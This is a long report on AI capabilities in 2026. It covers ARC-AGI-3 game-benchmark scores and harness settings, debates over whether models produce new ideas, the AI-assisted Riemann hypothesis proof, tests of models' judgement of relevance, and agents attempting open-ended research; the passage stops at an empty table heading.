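At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 percent, GPT-5.4 0.2 percent and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1 percent. Small specialised programs had done better on an earlier preview with only three hidden games. The best of them scored 12.58 percent by learning which actions would change the screen and trying those.

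### How the models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examines 160 runs by two newer models, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. The foundation's staff wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket, and by its sixth, the key that made the bucket pour or dip. It never combined the two, and it scored zero. The models also treated new games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and spent its moves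 testing ideas from Breakout.

Winning a level could even reinforce a mistake. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 moves while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept the same theory and never recovered. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often mentioned the right idea but then suggested that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and never acted on any theory for long.

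These failures are weaker evidence than they seem for critics who say that LLMs rely on resemblance to their training data, because some of the trouble came from the harness. This is the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving the model only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 squares, so this left room for at most 42 screens. A person with such a memory would also struggle to apply the lessons of one level to the next. GPT-5.5's habit of reconsidering what kind of game it was playing may have had the same cause.

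OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old history instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games nearly tripled, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth as many output tokens. The model's official score of 7.8 percent comes from the harder secret games, so comparing it with 38.3 percent would overstate the gain. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* is based on a similar mismatch, because Opus 5's 30.2 percent also came from the secret games.

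Chollet accepted OpenAI's main point. According to The Decoder, he replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but that a harness made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, is not. The foundation had seen Opus 4.6 go from zero to 97.1 percent on a version of one game with a harness that Duke University researchers had developed on a few public games. With the same harness, the model still scored zero on another game.

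The foundation also took the 97.1 percent as evidence that models can read the screens well enough, even though models receive them as text and people see a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning. The Duke result doesn't settle this, because a screen is easier to read once someone has supplied a strategy for the game.

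### The rise in scores

Scores on the secret games rose quickly from July. By September, ARC Prize was reporting results with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long histories, much as OpenAI had proposed. The table combines figures from the foundation's pages with those in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports the results the foundation announced on 4 December.

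| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. Marcus took this as support for his view that AI needs symbols. More thinking per move also made the model cheaper to run. With the standard harness, the highest effort setting scored 62.7 percent and cost about $26,000. The medium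 setting scored 38.6 percent and cost more, about $48,000, because the model took many more moves.

Scores jumped similarly in the contest for independent teams, whose systems must run without internet access. Four teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The best, led by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent, compared with the previous year's 24 percent. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent. Chen's entry finished 1.4 points behind, as confirmed in her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

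### Memory, practice or adaptation

Memory explains part of the rise. At the "high" effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter. But the adapter gives the model only its own earlier reasoning and no information about the games. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter score is arguably the fairer one to compare with theirs. The adapter also can't explain why scores rose steeply with the standard harness.

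Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on games of the same kind. The best evidence of such training in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

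Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved broadly on Witness, but by a smaller amount. He expects developers to target ARC-AGI-3 first and then cover more unusual cases, as happened with coding tests. In this way, a model could become competent at a very wide range of tasks without getting much better at tasks outside that range.

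Keeping the test games secret limits how much of a model's score practice can explain, because a model that has practised on similar games still has to discover the rules of each new one. The secrecy isn't perfect, since testing a company's model means sending the games to that company's computers. Entries in the contest, however, run offline on games that only the foundation and a few partners hold, so Tufa Labs' score of 72.56 percent shows that a high score is possible without a leak. But the teams built their entries for this benchmark, so their results are poor evidence of general intelligence.

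Results from smaller models suggest that skill at the grid puzzles does not carry over to the games. In ARC Prize's table of scores up to 20 November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7 percent on the puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) but only 2.55 percent on the games (ARC-AGI-3). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1 and 5.81 percent. If the leading models had only become good at coloured grids, these smaller models should have done better at the games too.

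The leading models most likely do adapt to new games, and practice on related tasks has probably made them better at it. A model that discovers what the keys do, guesses the goal and revises a wrong guess is adapting, even if it has practised doing so. How far this ability extends beyond games is less clear. In the *ACED* test of causal reasoning, GPT-6 Astra also had to experiment on unfamiliar systems, and it found a working repair in only about half of its attempts, though noisy measurements made that task harder than the games in some ways.

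This is strong evidence against the claim that systems built on LLMs cannot handle tasks absent from their training, but weaker evidence against Chollet's narrower claim about pretraining. The systems that mastered the games had much more than pretraining, and the foundation reported in spring 2026 that the latest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 with only pretraining and no long reasoning.

### What the score leaves out

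The foundation said in advance that a system would count as beating ARC-AGI-3 if it matched human efficiency on private games it had never seen. GPT-6.2 Astra did this on the games used to test companies' models, with the provider adapter. But the test measures efficiency only by the number of actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move, whereas human testers had about 20 minutes per game.

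The score also doesn't account for cost. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, or at most about $21 per game. AI prices are falling quickly, so this gap may not last.

A more basic omission is the model's earlier training, which matters a great deal in Chollet's definition. ARC-AGI-3 counts only what happens after a game begins. A perfect score therefore shows that a model can learn a new game from few actions, but not that it could have acquired this ability from as little experience as a person has.

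In the spring, the foundation said that current models can automate work only if they have enough knowledge of the field and get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. It said that human reasoning, by contrast, does not depend on knowledge of the field. That contrast seems too strong, since people also reason worse about subjects they don't know. But the point about feedback still holds after the new scores. The games hide their goals, but a player who wins a level moves on to the next one, which confirms that something worked, and many jobs provide no such signal.

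The foundation describes its tests as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and replaces each one as models close it. Supporters of scaling can fairly object that critics keep moving the target, but each version came with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike many predictions on both sides of this debate. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. This will be harder to score than a game, whose designer knows how to win it, because nobody can write down the correct new idea in advance.

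## Whether AI systems produce new ideas

Many critics say that AI models only recombine what people have written, and that more compute will never give them an idea of their own. Whether the critics are right depends on how new an idea has to be, since people also build on what others have done.

### Degrees of novelty

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within accepted rules, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. For example, geometers accepted Euclid's assumption about parallel lines for two thousand years, until a few dropped it in the nineteenth century and found consistent geometries in which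 the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees.

The boundaries between these kinds depend on how someone describes the rules. Dropping Euclid's assumption transformed geometry, but a logician could describe it as only exploring the space of possible assumptions. Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. Even the first kind of novelty is hard to establish for an LLM, because nobody knows everything in its training text. Unsolved mathematical problems help because a model that solves one can't have copied a published solution, although every ingredient of its solution may be old.

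The psychologist Mark Runco has a stricter definition. He thinks creativity also requires motives of one's own and an intention to create, and he calls what AI produces "pseudo-creativity". Budd and Scarfe (2026) discuss his definition in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, but doubt that these requirements matter for reasoning, since a jet does not fly like an albatross but still flies. Runco's definition may be right for art, but it doesn't help predict what a machine can discover.

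### What "only interpolation" means

Budd and Scarfe quote a textbook's claim that neural networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly, which is Marcus's old complaint in other terms. Interpolation has a clear meaning for a single quantity. A model trained on temperatures from 0 to 30 degrees interpolates at 20 and extrapolates at 40. With many quantities, a new case usually counts as interpolation if it is a weighted average of training examples, but almost no new case meets this definition.

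Suppose a model has seen 1,000 examples, each a list of independent random numbers. At any one position, a new example's number is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 values, so the chance that it is neither the highest nor the lowest is 999/1,001, or 99.8 percent. A weighted average can never fall outside the range of the examples, so the new example can be a weighted average of the old ones only if it is within their range at every position. The chance of that is 82 percent for lists of 100 numbers, 14 percent for 1,000, and about two in a billion for 10,000, the number of pixels in a small grey picture. Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued along these lines in 2021 that learning in high dimensions always amounts to extrapolation.

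Neighbouring pixels in real pictures are usually alike, so faces vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. A critic can therefore say that models interpolate between learned patterns rather than raw inputs. This is more plausible, but nobody can list those patterns for a large model, so the claim is as hard to test as Marcus's claim about the training space. Defining recombination at the level of symbols doesn't help either, because every proof, including Andrew Wiles's, recombines characters from a fixed alphabet.

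The textbook's statement fairly summarizes experiments in which researchers control the training data, such as the one in which a network learned to copy only even numbers. For a model trained on most of the published literature, it is more informative to ask experts which ideas in a particular result are new.

### Bold guesses and open-ended search

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in 2024 that discovery starts from beliefs that go beyond the data. They call this "data-belief asymmetry", according to Kempt and Lavie. Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900, eminent scientists thought that heavier-than-air machines were impractical, and several experimenters had crashed. A system trained on everything written by then would probably have agreed with the scientists. The Wright brothers believed otherwise, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments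 to get the data they lacked.

A system can test an unlikely idea without believing it. If 100 independent ideas each have a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63 percent. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude tried more than 600 approaches to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, according to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*. When its operator urged it to take a leap of faith, it answered, "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder." None of the approaches worked.

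A later attempt, led by a mathematician, succeeded. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, from the newsletter thezvi, includes a forecast in which Claude gave such an effort a 0.05 percent chance of succeeding within 40 days. So a model can contribute to a discovery that it would consider almost impossible. Felin and Holweg could fairly answer that the belief that it could be done came from the mathematician. Their argument is also stronger where failed trials have worse consequences. A failed proof wastes some computation, but a failed aircraft can waste months of work or kill someone, so somebody has to decide which unlikely idea deserves the effort.

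The physicist David Deutsch, following Karl Popper, holds that people create explanations by guessing and then looking for errors in their guesses, not by deriving them from observations. In a 2012 essay he recalled that every calendar he had seen had shown a year beginning with 19, yet the change to 20 did not surprise him, because he understood how calendars work. He thought artificial general intelligence would first require a theory of how minds create explanations.

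Deutsch's calendar example counts only against the crudest kind of learning from data, because a network that had learned to count would also have predicted the year 2000. A model that generates a proof and tries again when it fails is guessing and correcting errors. Deutsch's more serious point is that an answer can be correct without explaining anything, and mathematicians would make the same complaint about the proofs of 2026.

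Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist, argues against searching for a fixed goal because the steps towards an ambitious goal often look nothing like it. Budd and Scarfe give the example of YouTube, which began as a video dating site. In an experiment that Stanley published with Joel Lehman in 2011, simulated robots had to find their way through a maze in which heading for the exit led into dead ends. The program solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs when it bred from the robots that got closest to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when it bred from those that ended up somewhere new.

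A search for novelty soon covers a maze, which has few places to go, but in a larger space most new things are useless. Tim Rocktäschel and colleagues, whose work Budd and Scarfe also describe, add a second condition to exclude mere noise. Each product of an open-ended system must be hard to predict beforehand, but easier to predict for an observer who has seen more of the earlier products. Training on next-word prediction has a fixed goal, as Stanley complains, but engineers can still use the trained model in a search for novelty. The harder question for a scaling enthusiast is whether the model would recognise which novelties are worth keeping.

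### The mathematics of 2026

The year's results came from systems that pursued stated goals. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a model had settled the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but four points at the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a unit side give five. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that for large numbers of points, the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. Understanding AI describes this as the first time an LLM resolved a somewhat famous problem. In July, AI also helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial formulas can be reversed, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I.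 Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

A refutation of this kind needs only one working construction, so it fits what Boden calls exploratory creativity. Later results were proofs about infinitely many cases. In September OpenAI used around 10,000 AI agents to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In October it released hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI counts 706, while Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* counts 377.

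The best-known result concerned prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that as the count extends to larger numbers, the estimate's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the primes. He proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points on a single line.

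Claude's failed attempt in the summer produced a partial result. Mathematicians had known since 1989 that at least 40 percent of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.25 percent. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that allows the error to grow faster than the square root, as some power below 1. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for a wider family of functions.

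Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker is conventional rule-based software, not a neural network. The organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof the next day.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Alpöge's own note, which thezvi quotes at length, starts from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. The method for showing that an equation has few solutions is to construct a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If each solution counts 20 times, there can be at most 50 solutions.

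Mathematicians detect repeated zeros with calculus, but whole numbers cannot be differentiated in the ordinary way. Alpöge had found a simplified problem in which two very different ideas worked together, and he steered the work towards a realistic problem that resembled it. There, a chain of transformations called theta lifts took the place of repeated zeros. The note says that the simplified problem "led us" to the chain, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits the chain to Alpöge alone. Claude proposed that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, or a thousand links for a million numbers. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that there were tens of others like it.

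The timeline in Alpöge's note covers 41 days, from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to the generalised proof on 16 November, though some reports say the work took a month. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told an interviewer that solving the problem was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a report in which he says Alpöge seems to have had a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. Claude's failure in the summer gives this some support, since it tried hundreds of approaches then without finding the right one. But the two attempts aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's proof came out between them and Anthropic may have improved the model.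 Alpöge also couldn't have written the proof alone in those weeks. He admits he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

So the proof is good evidence that a model can supply ideas that surprise a leading specialist, but it does little to show that a model can choose the setting in which those ideas will work.

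### How new the ideas are

Experts have had the most time to examine the August result on the zeros. James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal for work on prime numbers, told Live Science that there were "new ideas in the Claude proof". Youness Lamzouri, another specialist, gave up on the paper after a couple of hours because it was too complicated. He instead read the published articles that Claude had drawn on, and noticed that an extra constraint made much of the difficult mathematics unnecessary. His own proof gave the same 67.25 percent and also showed that at most 11 percent of the zeros are both off the line and repeated.

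Anthropic describes the August result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. That description is compatible with Maynard's, since a new idea can grow out of old ones. The result also bears on Stanley's argument, because Claude reached it as a by-product of trying to prove something else. A search with a fixed goal can still turn up useful steps on the way if the searcher notices them, and Lamzouri noticed one that Claude had missed.

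OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis looks more like recombination. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it uses many things "that people had toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante. An argument that short must have a compact central idea, and specialists evidently had the parts. In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity, and it is still an achievement, since nobody had managed the combination before.

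Keating's first impression was that the full proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof, which doesn't necessarily mean that the ingredients are new to mathematics. Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was a breakthrough in theory building and how much came from existing techniques. Theory building means creating concepts that show why something is true, such as negative numbers, which make it possible to subtract three from two.

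Both men spoke within days of the announcement, when the proof existed only as code. Understanding of it has since advanced quickly. By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut the 17.4 million lines to 76,000 and made a more readable version of about 300,000. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an analysis in which Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explains the core of the argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves (a type of cubic equation), a special symmetry that some of these curves have, and theta functions.

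A central idea in Rubinstein's account is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. An example shows why these properties conflict. A whole number divisible by 2 ten times over is either zero or at least 1,024 in size, so if another argument proves that its size is less than 1,000, it must be zero. Divisibility seems to play the same role here as repeated zeros in Stepanov's method, which fits Alpöge's description of the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's.

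These readings allow a provisional answer to a test that Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, stated in March 2026. Understanding AI reports that he said mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that a proof needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. In October he still thought that proving the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and he suggested 2050 as a possible date.

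The forecast was wrong, but that does not mean the proof passes the test, because Tao may also have been wrong about what a proof needs. Nobody has yet identified a new type of mathematics in it. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist rather than a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as anyone can tell, it needed none. A new connection is more plausible, given Rubinstein's account. But the areas had been connected before, since Riemann used a theta function in his 1859 paper, so the novelty would have to lie in how the proof uses them.

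Alpöge's own view also counts against calling the proof a transformation in Boden's sense. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Alpöge thinks the real lesson is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. If the proof had supplied them, it would presumably be easier to follow. Still, the company Axiom extended the method to further families of functions within ten days, which suggests that the proof's ideas are more than a trick for a single problem. Axiom's work assumes three published theorems without proving them in Lean.

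Some mathematicians are dissatisfied for a different reason. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Radziwiłł as saying that the point of mathematics is to ask why, and that this proof does not answer the question. Tao compared such work to strip-mining, which takes the fruits and leaves the landscape barren, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering, as The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* recounts. These are reasonable complaints about what mathematics is for, but they don't show that the proof contains no new ideas. Lamzouri's work shows that people can sometimes extract an explanation from a machine's proof and build on it. AI now helps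 with that too. Rubinstein had Claude, Codex and Gemini write a 265-page exposition under his direction before he produced a 45-page outline of the shortened proof.

### Deep Blue or AlphaGo

In a post on 22 November, Marcus compared the achievement with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. Zador makes a similar comparison. Every theorem already follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means finding a path through a vast tree of possible arguments, much as Deep Blue searched a tree of possible moves. An AI trained on the literature of every field can search more widely than any person. If this is the right comparison, the proof came more from computing power than from insight, and it may be weak evidence about other kinds of thinking, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

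Zador tried to measure this breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs, two found with AI and three by people, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was the broadest on both of his measures. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between steps crossed between fields. This supports the idea that the model's strength is combining distant subjects, but the evidence is rough. A program assigned the fields from names in the files, and Alpöge has admitted that his code was full of unnecessary material.

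The size of the code has also encouraged the comparison with brute force. Alpöge said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated this. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later explained it was a joke. The proof shrank by 99.6 percent in five days, so it was long because nobody had tidied it, and its length is little evidence of how Claude found it.

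The main weakness of the comparison is that a proof offers far more choices than a chess position. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, and Deep Blue could examine some 200 million positions a second. A step in a proof can introduce any object, definition or earlier theorem, so examining every option is even less feasible than in Chollet's search for programs. Claude must have learned in training to judge well which paths were promising, whereas experts wrote much of Deep Blue's evaluation of positions by hand.

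The mathematician Kit Yates prefers a different precedent. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, after a move that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators first took the move for a mistake, and Go players later studied it. AlphaGo's networks chose which moves to examine, so its search was selective in the way that a search for proofs has to be. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain resembles Move 37 in that an expert found it startling and then, on reflection, natural. ("And yet, what else could it be?" Alpöge wrote.)

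AlphaGo is the better comparison for how the search worked, but it was also a specialist, whereas Claude is a general model. Understanding AI nevertheless raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for such proofs doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that the same models could still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Research ideas outside mathematics

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested the novelty of AI's ideas more directly, in their own field. They recruited more than 100 specialists in natural language processing to write research ideas or to review both the specialists' ideas and an LLM's without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the LLM's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the specialists' ideas 4.84. The LLM's ideas seemed slightly less feasible, and only about 200 of the 4,000 it generated on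 each topic were distinct.

In a 2025 follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested the quality of the ideas by assigning them at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing it up. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. Scores for the LLM's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas, and the LLM's earlier advantage disappeared. Apparently, reviewers had found some ideas attractive on paper because their problems were not yet visible.

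Reviewers may also judge an idea to be new because they haven't read the earlier work. In 2025, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look specifically for borrowing in 50 research documents written by AI. The experts judged that 24 percent of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without acknowledgement. In mathematics, old or incorrect work is less likely to be mistaken for a new result, because famous open problems are known to be unsolved and a program can check the answer.

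These studies used models from 2024 or soon after, which could not have proved any of the theorems of 2026, so their results are a poor guide to the quality of current models' ideas. The studies are more useful for working out how to measure that quality. A fair test has to include carrying out the ideas, which took researchers more than 4,300 hours in the 2025 study.

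## Whether models can tell what matters in open-ended work

Nobody can spend 4,300 hours testing every idea on a list, so researchers first have to judge which ideas are worth testing. Philosophers who cite the frame problem doubt that a program can make such judgements. They doubt several abilities that researchers can test separately: ignoring an irrelevant fact, finding a relevant one in a long text, noticing a consideration that nobody mentioned, and choosing a problem worth working on.

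### How attention weighs an input

Attention is the part of a transformer that most resembles a mechanism for judging relevance. Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The suitcase was too small for the trophy, so Ana bought a bigger". The model turns the last word, "bigger", into a list of numbers called a query, and each earlier word into a list called a key. To score an earlier word, it multiplies each number in the query by the corresponding number in that word's key and adds the products.

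In a simplified version, the first number in a key records whether something was too small, and the second records whether it is an object. The query from "bigger" is (2, 1). The network converts each score, s, to e^s and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to one.

| Earlier word | Key | Score | e^s | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| suitcase | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 84% |
| trophy | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 11% |
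| so | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 4% |

The network mixes information from the three words in these proportions, so "suitcase" has the most influence on what comes next. Real models use much longer lists, whose numbers rarely have such clear meanings, and repeat the process many times in every layer.

Irrelevant text reduces the weight on relevant words. Adding 1,000 words that each score 0 cuts the weight on "suitcase" from 84 to 2 percent. Its score would have to rise from 3 to about 8.6 to bring the weight back to 84 percent. Training can produce scores that high, so this isn't a fixed limit, but a model has to distinguish relevant from irrelevant words more sharply in a long text than in a short one.

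Attention solves part of the frame problem. A transformer scores every earlier word, much as Dennett's robot R2D1 labelled every fact, but each score takes only a few hundred operations and chips calculate many scores at once.

That addresses speed, but not where the standard of relevance comes from. Training sets the queries and keys, largely using text by people who had already decided what was worth mentioning. A model could therefore be good at judging relevance in situations people often describe, but bad at it when the decisive fact is so obvious that hardly anyone writes it down.

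### Distracting facts and unstated ones

In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant clauses to school arithmetic problems in *GSM-Symbolic* to test whether they would distract models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't change the total of 190, yet several models subtracted the five. The added clauses reduced accuracy by as much as 65 percent, and by about 17.5 percent for o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so the models had probably learned to use them all. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it predates almost all reasoning models.

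*NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested models on long texts. It hid one sentence in each text, such as one saying that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and asked which character had been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share no important words, so a model has to connect them by knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models scored less than half as well as they had on short texts. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 to 69.7 percent. We would expect this from dilution when no matching word gives the right sentence a high score.

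But more text does not always hurt. GPT-6 Astra did better on the *ACED* test when given the full history of its experiments. Nearly all of that history was relevant, so the result is weak evidence about whether irrelevant text distracts models, but it shows that a current model can use a longer record.

Models had more trouble when a consideration was left unstated. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, the Sri Lankan engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car behind. In February 2026 a version with a car wash spread online, and the company Opper tested 53 models on it. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that 42 of them said to walk. Yubo Li and colleagues later found that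 in six open models, the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as strongly as the goal of washing the car.

Dennett's first robot made the same kind of mistake with the bomb on the wagon. The models surely had the information that a car wash needs a car, but they didn't use it. People often write that short trips are better on foot and have little reason to write that the car must come too. IBM Think replied that the question is also ambiguous about what the person wants, which seems a weak excuse for the repair-shop version. The models are now old, so the episode is better evidence of where learned relevance goes wrong than of how a model at the end of 2026 would answer.

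### Six days on an open question

A trick question is missing one fact, but in research the relevant considerations change as the work goes on, and nobody points out when an approach is no longer worth the effort. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other on how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble what a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for its own running costs, further credit for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

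They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, since 9 of the 11 who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent half its budget for running costs.

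The agents obtained reviews of their work from other AI systems. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most damaging, such as the hand-picked examples, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to start again. They had received the relevant criticism but failed to see how much it mattered.

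Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness produced nearly all the same failures, but GPT-6 Astra and the later Claude models have not been tested this way. The agents were also given their questions, so they never had to decide what to investigate.

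### How models do on real assignments

Companies' records cover far more work, though most of it is less open-ended. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents completed, without help, the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rates varied widely by kind of work (some of these rates are from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

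| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
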